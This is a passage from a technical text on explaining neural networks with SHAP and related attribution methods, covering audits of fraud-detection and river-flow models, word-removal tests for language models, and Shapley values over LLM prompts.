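*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) audited a GRU that the fraud-detection company Feedzai had trained to recognise stolen bank accounts. The network had far more inputs than the three in the glucose networks. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70 per cent were logins, 20 per cent transactions and 10 per cent changes to the account, such as a new password or device. The GRU processes a client's events in order and scores each transaction. On test data it caught 79.9 per cent of the fraud, with false alarms on 0.89 per cent of the legitimate cases.

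Some earlier audits of recurrent networks froze the hidden state and applied SHAP only to the latest event, which therefore received all the credit. TimeSHAP varies the whole sequence instead. It assigns credit either to each event with all its variables or to each variable with its whole history. It is a baseline version of SHAP because it replaces the events or variables left out with their average values from the training data.

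The median sequence had about 139 events, far too many for an exact calculation, so the method first merges the old ones. It divides the sequence into an older and a more recent block and computes the exact SHAP values of the two blocks, which requires only four groups. The recent block starts with just the latest event, and the method moves the boundary back one event at a time until the older block's SHAP value lies between −0.025 and 0.025. It then treats the older block as a single player. This reduced the median number of players to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough for exact values within a limit of 32,000 groups from 10 to 58.3 per cent.

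Merging the older events into one block can hide events that matter, because positive and negative contributions within the block can cancel. The estimates also remained noisy. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of the SHAP values was 0.98 times their mean, compared with 1.71 times without merging. Values near zero inflate this ratio, but an auditor still shouldn't read much into small differences between events.

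To score single cells (one variable at one event), TimeSHAP merges the cells that seem unimportant. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with 60 events and 10 variables, or 600 cells. If two events and three variables have high scores, TimeSHAP scores the six cells where they cross separately. It merges the remaining cells of each important event and each important variable into one group apiece, which gives five groups. The old events form another group and all other cells form the last, so TimeSHAP computes 13 scores in total.

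On average, the latest event received 41 per cent of the score and the earlier events 59 per cent. In one alarm, after 286 events, the latest transaction received only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier received 0.48. A login and several transactions followed the change, a sequence fraud analysts know from many stolen accounts.

Bento and colleagues explained only alarms, and they averaged over the first alarm in each sequence to get the 41 per cent, so the figure is not a general measure of how much history the network uses. Using first alarms probably favours the latest event, because a first alarm occurs when the latest transaction's score passes the threshold. Replacing events with something other than the average event could also change the figure.

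The most useful finding was that the client's age had the third-largest average contribution (0.090), after the transaction type (0.29) and the event type (0.092). A high score for age might be justified, since criminals often target older people, but it could also mean that the network discriminates. Bento and colleagues later compared false-positive rates by age and found a higher rate for older clients, but they don't report the size of the difference.

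This second audit is independent of SHAP because it counts the network's mistakes against known outcomes. The SHAP values indicate that the network uses age, and the error rates show that older clients fare worse, but neither result proves that the use of age causes the extra false alarms. Older clients may also differ in their devices, locations or habits, so the disparity could persist in a network that never receives their age. An auditor could test the connection by substituting a younger age in each false alarm involving an older client, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how many alarms disappear.

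A bank could also have compared error rates by age without SHAP, since age is an obvious attribute to check. SHAP is more useful when it draws attention to an input nobody had thought to check. Something like this happened with two inputs whose SHAP values were exactly zero in every sequence. The team looked at the raw data and found that both columns were constant, and therefore useless. A constant input always gets a SHAP value of zero when averages are used as stand-ins, so these scores don't show what the network would do if the values changed.

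### Rivers that rise in warm weather

Hydrologists use LSTMs to calculate a river's flow from the weather in its catchment, the area of land that drains into it. In an early study titled *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) examined networks for two catchments, one with snow and one without. They reported that the patterns inside the networks agreed with hydrologists' qualitative understanding.

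Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, studied 672 North American catchments in which an LSTM predicted the flow well. For each, they estimated impulse responses, which describe how the simulated flow reacts, day by day, to a brief rise in a single input. The inputs were rainfall, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water that would evaporate or pass through plants if the supply were unlimited).

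In more than 70 per cent of rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain. This is physically implausible, because warmth dries the land when there is no snow to melt. In snow-dominated catchments, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration as a driver of snowmelt. Neither problem was apparent from the accuracy of the predictions.

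Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal patterns in the data, missing inputs and training on a mixture of different kinds of catchment. The mixture could have an effect similar to that of meals in the glucose data. Warm days bring more water where there is snow, and a network trained on catchments with and without snow may apply that rule to both.

A rise in temperature alone is an unusual input, since estimates of potential evapotranspiration normally rise with temperature. A network that attributes snowmelt to potential evapotranspiration instead of temperature may still predict flow correctly on an ordinary warm day, when both rise. An auditor interested in next week's flow should therefore raise them together. That would probably not remove the problem in rainy catchments, where the networks link short rises in either input to higher flow, according to *Evaluating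 The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, the journal article on the same study.

The right test again depends on how the network is used. To estimate the effects of climate change, a hydrologist may raise the temperature inputs over many years and leave the rainfall unchanged. As with the dosing tool, this creates combinations that the training data lack, and the network's response to them is the study's result. According to the journal article, learning from correlations can make forecasts less robust in extreme weather and in a changing climate.

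Bayati and colleagues judged the responses against hydrological principles. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, prefers to compare the network's behavior with the river's. He estimates how flow responds to rainfall in both the network's simulated flows and the measured ones, allowing the response to vary with rainfall intensity and ground wetness. This comparison could also show that an expert's expectation was wrong, if the network's response matched the river's but not the expected one.

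This test is less suited to finding false causes, because the weather inputs are correlated in the river's records too. If warm spells tended to coincide with some unmeasured source of water, the measured flow would seem to respond to warmth, and a network that had learned this association would pass.

### Several methods on one river

An auditor with no outside check might look for agreement among attribution methods. In 2023, Ley, Bormann and Casper tried this in *Exploring different explainable artificial intelligence algorithms applied to a LSTM*, using a network that predicts the flow of the Ems, a lowland river in Germany. They applied four gradient-based methods, including GradientSHAP, and two methods that alter the inputs, including permutation. For each day, they counted how many past days mattered to the predicted flow.

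All the methods gave the same seasonal pattern, with the network needing few days of weather data in the wet spring and more in the dry summer and autumn. This pattern is probably a real property of the network, since it doesn't depend on one method. But the number of days differed between methods, and Ley and colleagues judged all the results reasonable, so an engineer who needs that number would get a different answer from each method.

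Ley and colleagues also noticed that the network used more past days when the soil was drier. They took this as evidence that it has learned that soil water is the main driver of the flow. The evidence is weak, because any two quantities that rise and fall once a year are likely to be correlated. It would be stronger if the network also used more past days in a dry summer than in a wet one.

For another river, even the pattern differed between methods. Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani (2026), in *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction*, combined five LSTMs to predict the daily flow of the Ajichay in Iran. The model explained 81 per cent of the variance in one test year and 91 in the other. They ranked its 17 inputs by permutation importance, by the average size of the gradient and by the size of the weights connecting each input to the LSTMs' gates.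 Some of the ranks follow, with 1 as the most important.

| Input | Permutation | Gradient | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow over three days | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Variability of flow over three days | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Flow on the previous day | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Rainfall, zone 1 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| Temperature, zone 1 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Temperature, zone 2 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Temperature, zone 3 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
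| Temperature, zone 4 | 15 | 10 | 2 |

Across all 17 inputs, the rank correlation between permutation and gate weights is about −0.5, so an input that ranks high by one method tends to rank low by the other. The rank correlation between permutation and gradients is about 0.4.

The four temperatures rank last by permutation and second to fifth by gate weights. The summary statistics suggest that this is because the four columns are a single temperature series with a fixed correction for altitude. The mean, minimum and maximum temperatures are each 1.95 degrees lower in zone 2 than in zone 1, 5.2 degrees lower in zone 3 and about 8.95 degrees lower in zone 4. If so, the four columns would have become identical when Saadatfar and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1.

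Saadatfar and colleagues describe their permutation test as removing one input at a time. Whether they shuffled or deleted a temperature input, three copies of it remained, so the low ranks are weak evidence about how much the model depends on temperature.

The gate weights are no more reliable. A large positive weight on one copy can cancel a large negative weight on another, so the model could have large weights on temperature and still ignore it. Saadatfar and colleagues combine the three rankings into an overall one, which puts the temperature of zone 3 fourth and that of zone 1 eleventh, but this difference is meaningless if the two inputs are copies.

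### Counting the faults that audits miss

In both the glucose and fraud audits, separate evidence confirmed a fault that a suspicious attribution had suggested. Such cases prove that SHAP can lead auditors to real faults, but they can't establish how often it does. If auditors examined 100 networks, became suspicious of ten and confirmed a fault in all ten, the published record would look the same whether the other 90 contained one fault or forty.

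Auditors also tend to investigate surprising plots and accept the ones they expected. An expected plot is less reassuring the more often a faulty network would produce one. For example, the plain glucose network's plot at 60 minutes correctly put the glucose sensor first and showed carbohydrates raising the forecast. Only the insulin row was wrong, and an auditor without a firm expectation about insulin would have approved the network.

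The choice of examples also limits what an audit can find. Bento and colleagues explained only alarms, so they could not have discovered an input that leads the network to overlook fraud. To find one, an audit would have to explain confirmed frauds with low scores.

The river study could help measure how many faults SHAP misses. Bayati and colleagues know in which catchments the simulated flow responds implausibly to temperature. Hydrologists could draw SHAP summary plots for these catchments and for unaffected ones, then give them to auditors who don't know which are which. The share of affected catchments that the auditors identify would be the detection rate for this one fault, and the share of unaffected catchments they wrongly flag would be the false alarm rate.

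## Experiments on removing words from a language model's input

An auditor of the glucose network could raise the insulin input slightly and watch how the forecast changes. A word can't be raised or lowered slightly, so to find out whether a language model relies on it, the auditor has to remove or replace it. The model then receives an artificial text.

Removing a word raises the same problem as removing a lag, because neighbouring words help predict one another much as neighbouring hours do. BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in hidden words, gives a rough measure of how predictable words are from their context. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) hid one word at a time in three collections of English text, and BERT predicted the hidden word correctly 49, 60 and 65 per cent of the time. The words around a gap therefore carry much of the missing information, and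 whatever the auditor puts in the gap may clash with them.

### Ways to remove a word

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." An auditor could remove "great" from it in several ways.

| Method | What the model receives | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's also, clearly, fun." | Later words change position, and the rest may be ungrammatical |
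| Mask token | A special symbol in place of "great" | The model may never have learned what the symbol means |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent "great" | No real word has this representation |
| Blocked attention | The whole sentence, but no position can draw on "great" | The model may never have met such a gap |
| Likely substitute | "It's also, clearly, good fun." | The substitute has a meaning of its own |

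Deleting "great" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "Lumpur" after "Kuala" would not. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead, because deletion shifts the other tokens and may change how the text divides into tokens. The first four methods resemble baseline SHAP, since they treat a missing word the same way in every sentence. Substitution resembles conditional SHAP. The equivalent of marginal SHAP would draw a replacement word from an unrelated text, which might produce a nonsensical sentence such as "It's also, clearly, Tuesday fun."

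The choice of replacement can make even a comma look important. A classifier gave Kim and colleagues' example sentence a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977, but replacing it with a padding token, which normally fills empty space, lowered it to 0.890. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to neural networks' tendency to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

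### Averaging over likely substitutes

Their remedy, input marginalization, uses BERT to estimate how probable each word in its vocabulary is at the position of the removed word, given the rest of the sentence. The classifier then runs on the sentence with each candidate in place, and the method averages the outputs:

p(positive | word i unknown) = Σ p(w | other words) × p(positive | sentence with w at position i),

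where the sum runs over the candidates w. The score of the original word is the drop in log₂(p/(1 − p)) from the full sentence to this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so the method skips candidates with a probability of 0.00001 or less.

For the comma, BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002. Inserting "not" lowers the classifier's output to 0.457, but "not" is too unlikely to affect the average much. If the comma itself had the remaining probability of 0.989, the average would be 0.978 and the comma would score 0.07, compared with 2.53 when padding is used. In SHAP's terms, the average is the conditional value function when every word but one is known.

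Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on 700 sentences from film reviews. They replaced up to 20 per cent of the words in each sentence, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A lower area is better because it means confidence fell faster. Input marginalization reached 0.497, compared with 0.528 for scores based on zeros and 0.517 for scores based on an unknown-word token.

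Input marginalization also gave lower scores to words that people had labelled neutral, averaging 0.053 compared with 0.175 when words were replaced with zeros. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because many neutral words, such as "to", are easy to guess from their neighbours, and input marginalization gives easily guessed words low scores whatever the classifier does with them.

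### The circularity of deletion tests

Kim and colleagues used BERT to choose the replacement words in their test, just as their method does. Pham and colleagues suspected that this favoured the method, so they repeated the comparison and added scores based on plain deletion. They ran the test in two forms, one that deleted the important words and one that replaced them with BERT's best guess. The table gives the areas for classifiers built on BERT; lower areas are again better.

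| Data and form of test | Input marginalization | Deletion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, test substitutes words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, test substitutes words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method won when the test removed words in the same way as the method.

A deletion score is the drop in the model's output when a word is deleted, so no other ranking can do better on the first step of a test that deletes words. Ranking by deletion score probably keeps this advantage at later steps, but this is not guaranteed because the effect of removing a word can depend on which others are already missing.

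The test therefore can't show that a replacement was sensible. If padding disrupts a classifier, scores computed by replacing words with padding will mark the comma as important. A test that also replaces the comma with padding will cause the same disruption and seem to confirm the score. Zhao and colleagues' results for time series reversed in a similar way when they changed the replacement from the mean to likely values.

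Pham and colleagues also used tests that avoid this bias. In one, they deleted the highest-scoring 10 per cent of words from every film review and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent to 74.6 per cent when they chose the words by deletion scores, to 76.2 per cent when they used input marginalization, and to 89.2 per cent when they chose words at random. Both methods had therefore found informative words, and deletion did slightly better. When they removed 20 or 30 per cent of the words, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. As with lags, though, the retrained classifiers may use different inputs from the original.

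In another test, they randomised the classifier's final layer, which should change any score that describes the classifier. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the substitute for "hot" was nearly always "hot" itself, and the word's score stayed near zero through three randomisations. As with conditional permutation of nearly identical lags, a score of zero does not show that the classifier ignores the word.

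Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on longer reading-comprehension texts. The popular explanation method LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, deletes about half the words in each copy. On those copies, accuracy fell by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points respectively. Some of this loss must come from missing information rather than the strangeness of the text. But when the researchers filled LIME's gaps with BERT's guesses, its explanations did slightly better in all the retraining tests, though they agreed no better with the words that people had highlighted.

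Realistic substitutes may thus matter little when one word is missing but more when many are. This is a concern for SHAP because it also uses the model's output when most of the words are missing.

### What the random seed contributes

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that explanations based on deleting words can mislead readers. Readers take the explanation to describe what the model learned from data, but the model's output on strange text may depend largely on its random initial weights. They consider the more common objection, that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the text was strange, too weak. For a single trained model, they argue, the cause is clear, because the output changed when the words did.

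One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its classification of "delightful", an auditor replaces the word with a mask token and compares the outputs. The mask token was never in the dictionary, so the training examples did not determine the output for it. Training again with another random seed might change that output and therefore the score for "delightful". Random starting coefficients similarly affected the credit for duplicate lags.

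Hase and colleagues measured how five ways of removing words affected classifiers' accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the related model RoBERTa on film reviews and on sentence pairs, and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. On the film reviews, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate with deletion than with blocked attention.

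Replacing words with likely substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This could happen even if the resulting text was fluent. For example, BERT might fill a gap in a positive review with "dull". The classifier would be right to call the new sentence negative, but the experiment would count that as an error.

### Training a model on text with missing words

A developer can make a model familiar with missing words by training it on text with words removed. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

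Training a model on incomplete text also changed the scores that explanations received. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the model's confidence when the auditor removes the words an explanation marks as important. Hase and colleagues tested a crude method that tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the highest score. On yes/no questions about a passage, removing the words it chose lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points on average, but only by 31.6 points for a model trained on incomplete text. They think confidence is easier to push to an extreme when inputs are unlike the training data. A high score may therefore show only that a method has found gaps that strongly affect the model's confidence.

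In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, masking between 0 and 100 per cent of the words in half of each batch and leaving the other half intact. This did not reduce accuracy on intact text. When every word was masked, models fine-tuned without masking did worse than always giving the most common answer, while those fine-tuned with it roughly matched that baseline.

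They also ran a statistical test on the models' internal activations. The test consistently accepted masked text as in-distribution only for models trained with masks. They note that such a test can never prove that an input is in-distribution.

Masking the highest-scoring words in these models usually hurt accuracy more than masking random words. Scores computed by masking did best. On film reviews, masking one word at a time gave a faithfulness score of 51.6, compared with 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for the size of the gradient. Masking-based scores still have the circular advantage, and they have it in every round because Madsen and colleagues recalculated the scores after each round of masking. The advantage matters less here because the score and the test both depend on how the model handles masked words, which it learned from data.

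Training on masked texts also changes what the scores mean. A classifier that sees incomplete texts with their original labels learns to estimate the probability of each label from the remaining words. Its output then approximates a conditional value function, as in the load-forecasting transformer of Hertel and colleagues, and a word that can be predicted from the others will get little credit when it alone is masked. An auditor cannot use either approach on a model that a developer has already trained without masks.

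### Models that predict the next word

Mask tokens appeared throughout the original training of BERT and RoBERTa. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token only from the ones before it, and many were never trained on masks. But their training text includes many broken sentences, so they might tolerate gaps.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested this on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model. They fine-tuned one to classify texts and used the other, Google's instruction-tuned release, unchanged. They removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the words in film reviews, starting with those an attribution method had marked as important. A text counted as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original sentences. When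 KernelSHAP selected the words, the shares of off-distribution texts were as follows:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0% | 74.1% |
| Words written by another language model | 0.7–0.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version are ambiguous because, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note, fine-tuning can erase the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text. The measure may therefore have failed to detect text that was just as odd. The high figures also depend on which words are missing. When the auditor chose words by gradient size, deleting them put only 19.9 per cent of texts off-distribution for the instruction-tuned version, while replacing them with mask tokens still put 94.8 per cent there.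 Mask tokens were among the safest choices for BERT, so a recommendation for one kind of model can fail for another.

The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods looked best. For each review, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how many words had to be replaced before the model's answer changed, using seven kinds of replacement. The rankings agreed well for the fine-tuned version, but for the instruction-tuned version they agreed only when another language model had written the new words. An auditor who deleted words from that version's input could have picked a different best method from one who used mask tokens.

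Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three language models as editors to write the new words. Given a text with gaps and a target label, an editor fills the gaps so that the text fits the label. The test first replaces the 10 per cent of words that the attribution method scores highest, then adds 10 per cent at a time, up to half the text, until the model's answer changes. An attribution method is considered better if fewer words have to be replaced to change the answer.

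With one of these editors, flipping the fine-tuned version's classification of film reviews required editing 33.5 per cent of the words when they were selected by gradient size, 44.1 per cent when selected using KernelSHAP and 44.6 per cent when selected at random. KernelSHAP was hardly better than chance, perhaps partly because of sampling error. On news articles, no method consistently beat chance for the instruction-tuned version.

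The editors avoid strange text, but they bias the test toward words where an edit can flip the answer, which are not always the words that produced it. In "The film is good", an editor can reverse the meaning by changing "is" to "isn't". A method would then score well for choosing "is", even if the model had based its answer on "good".

### A shared baseline in recommendation

Deletion tests are also common outside language. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (September 2026), Pandey, Katariya and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on networks that make predictions from a user's history. One task was to predict from 100 past interactions whether the user would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds.

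Pandey and colleagues used two networks of the same design to avoid off-distribution inputs. They trained the first on complete histories and used it to compute the attributions. They trained the second on histories in which each interaction had a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by zeros. To test an attribution method, they sorted the interactions by score into 20 groups of five, replaced one group at a time with zeros and ran the second network. They then correlated the groups' average scores with the network's average output. A correlation of −1 is the best result, because it means removing higher-scoring groups lowers the output more.

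| Method | Network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | Convolutional | −0.986 |
| KernelSHAP | Convolutional | −0.978 |
| Integrated Gradients | Convolutional | −0.972 |
| LIME | Convolutional | −0.582 |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional | 0.067 |
| Attention weights with gradients | Transformer | −0.825 |
| Attention weights alone | Transformer | 0.930 |

All the gradient-based and perturbation-based methods that needed a baseline used zeros, as did the masking and the test. Pandey and colleagues present this as a matter of consistency, but it gives those methods the same kind of advantage that Pham and colleagues found for words. This advantage can't explain the whole ranking, because LIME used zeros and did poorly, while attention weights combined with gradients did well without a baseline. To measure the advantage, researchers could train another version of the second network on histories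 with interactions deleted. Deletion is more natural here than in a sentence, because a shorter history looks like a newer user's.

The second network was trained on histories with about five zeros in random places, but the test puts the zeros where the scores are highest, which random masking would rarely do. It is also not the network that the attributions describe, so a method could do well by finding interactions that any good network would use. The correlations compare averages over all test histories, so a method could get a correlation close to −1 while being wrong about many individual users.

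### Current large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly compared several replacements for removed words on current large language models to see whether the ranking of attribution methods changes. Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether larger models tolerate missing words better. Gemma-2b has about two billion parameters and is far weaker than today's leading models, so its results may not carry over to them. The results also don't show the effect of instruction tuning, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared Gemma-2b with a version fine-tuned for each task.

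Researchers still use different replacements for removed words. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces important tokens with whitespace. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, replaces words with padding and blurs parts of the image. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens and asserts that they introduce no off-distribution artefacts. That may be true of some models, but the 98.5 per cent figure for Gemma shows that it needs testing for each one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the replacement and recommends comparing methods under identical changes to the text. Using identical changes makes a comparison consistent, but it can still favour methods that use the same replacement as the test.

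Another bias comes from the number of words removed. Huang and Chan (2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the rest with zeros, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Suppose one method scores four words 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both rank the words identically, but the first method keeps 25 per cent of them on average and the second keeps 45 per cent. The second can look better simply because the model receives more of the text.

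Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes their averages equal. In the example, taking the square root of the first method's scores gives exactly the second's. They applied the corrected test to the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When the test measured how well the highest-scoring words alone preserved the model's output, no attribution method was best overall. The correction equalises the number of missing words, but it does not solve the off-distribution problem, because each run still gives the model a text in which zeros replace whole words.

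Some developers have begun to train larger models on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with about eight billion parameters that learns to restore text in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked. Guide Labs argues that a mask is therefore a familiar way to represent missing information, and reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Familiar masks would answer the objection about random seeds, but a low score still would not show that a word is unused, because a model that is good at restoring "hot" before "air balloons" may hardly change its output when the word is missing.

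## Shapley values applied to the prompts of large language models

Deleting one word from a prompt shows what the model does without that word. A Shapley value averages the word's effect over many versions of the prompt, most of which lack other words too. To compute it for a model that generates text, an auditor must decide which parts of the prompt to treat as players, how to turn an answer into a number, and what input to give the model when a player is missing.

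### Players, answers and gaps

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) treats each token or word of the prompt as a player. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses data fields as players, such as the symptoms in a patient description. Using larger players saves computing time, as it does with blocks of lags.

The most direct way to express the output as a number is to take the log-probability of a particular answer. A positive Shapley value then means that the token's presence raised this log-probability relative to the baseline, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains. For questions with two possible answers, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) uses the log-odds, log(p(A)/p(B)). The model and the text fully determine both numbers.

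Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so auditors often compare written answers instead. TokenSHAP represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and measures how similar it is to the answer to the full prompt. llmSHAP does the same with embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes to represent each answer's meaning. Similarity can miss what the auditor cares about. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share nearly all their words, so a part of the prompt that reverses the advice could get little credit. A high score for "fever" also means only that the word helps to reproduce the original answer, not that it makes any particular diagnosis more likely.

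Both methods represent a player's absence by deleting it from the prompt. Deletion works better for a list of symptoms than for a sentence, because a shorter list is still an ordinary list. But a model may treat a deleted symptom as one the patient doesn't have, when the auditor meant that it is unknown whether the patient has it.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name but uses a different method. It stores the tokens of a source text and lets those with the most similar preceding text vote on the next word of the answer. A token's Shapley value measures how much it contributes to the vote giving the right word. The method can find passages that support an answer, but it never runs the language model with parts of the text missing, so it doesn't test whether the model used them.

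### When two parts of a prompt repeat a fact

In a simple example, a prompt has three parts: a statement that a meeting is on Tuesday, a repetition of that statement, and a question about which day the meeting is on. The model answers "Tuesday" with probability 1 if it receives the question and at least one of the statements, and with probability 0 otherwise.

The question completes the answer when it joins after at least one statement, which happens in four of the six orders. The first statement completes it only when it joins after the question and before the second statement, which happens in one order. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the question and 1/6 for each statement.

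With only one statement, the question and the statement would get 1/2 each. Repeating the fact once lowers its total credit from 1/2 to 1/3. With k copies, the question gets k/(k + 1) and each copy gets 1/(k(k + 1)). Ten copies together get only 1/11, although the model can't answer without at least one of them. If the auditor treats all the copies as a single player, that player gets 1/2 again.

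Leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each part from the full prompt, would be 0 for both statements. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* gives the same problem as its reason for using Shapley values. When a model's output depends on a vote across several places in a text, changing any one of them barely affects the output.

Neither score shows which statement the model used. A model that takes the day from the first statement, and uses the second only if the first is missing, gives the same outputs as a model that does the reverse. An auditor can distinguish the two models by making the statements disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, put three conflicting passwords into a long text and found that language models consistently gave the first one.

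### TokenSHAP's shortcut

TokenSHAP scores a token by taking the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain it and subtracting the average over those that don't. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the result a Shapley value, even though TokenSHAP weights all sampled prompts equally and Shapley's rule weights them by size. The table shows the scores from several methods for the meeting prompt, assuming that similarity is 1 when the answer is "Tuesday" and 0 otherwise. TokenSHAP's scores are shown before its final normalisation.

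| Method | First statement | Second statement | Question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TokenSHAP, all seven non-empty prompts | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| TokenSHAP, single deletions only | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| llmSHAP, sliding window of two parts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |

TokenSHAP comes close to the exact Shapley values when it includes every combination of tokens. But it always starts with the prompts that lack exactly one token and adds a random sample of the other combinations. If that sample is empty, it ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does, and both statements of the fact get negative scores. The published pseudocode takes a minimum where a maximum seems to be intended, so code that followed it literally would never remove more than one token at a time.

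Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra samples clearly helped only when they covered at least 40 per cent of all combinations. That means about 400 prompts for ten tokens and 420,000 for twenty.

The other test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the original words. On average, the original words scored higher by 0.033 with TokenSHAP, by 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 was asked to rate the words, and by 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so chance seems to produce about half of TokenSHAP's advantage. The test also assumes that the model ignores the inserted words. If an inserted word did change the answer, a high score for it would be correct.

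### Random output and what caching fixes

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Shapley's theorem, however, assumes that every group of players has one fixed payoff. Naudot and colleagues examined which axioms still hold when the payoff varies.

Efficiency fails if the auditor reruns the model for every comparison. For instance, the calculation adds the payoff of the first statement and the question once and subtracts it once. These terms cancel if both come from the same run, but separate runs can give different answers and leave a remainder. The remainders average to zero over many repetitions, so efficiency still holds on average.

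Caching solves this by storing one answer for each combination and reusing it, which also reduces the number of runs for ten players from 10,240 to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues prove that the cached version satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but they warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

The dummy axiom gives less protection than this result suggests, because random variation changes the recorded payoffs even when a part has no effect on the model's probabilities. If each payoff varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score of an irrelevant part in a three-part prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.075. Caching doesn't reduce this noise, because the calculation for any one part uses each combination only once. The auditor can halve it by running every combination four times and caching the averages, which also keeps the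 total exact. If the model reports its probabilities, the auditor can use those and avoid the problem.

Naudot and colleagues also tested two methods that need less computation. One is leave-one-out. The other slides a window along the prompt, computes Shapley values for the players inside the window while keeping all the others present, and averages each player's values over the windows that contain it. In the table, a window of two parts gives identical statements different credit because of their positions, so this method violates symmetry as well as efficiency.

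They ran the methods on GPT-4.1-mini, giving it between four and ten symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. The cached Shapley values agreed most consistently with the uncached ones. Agreement fluctuated noticeably for leave-one-out, and a window of three symptoms was in between. The faster methods' running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms, while that of the full calculation grew exponentially.

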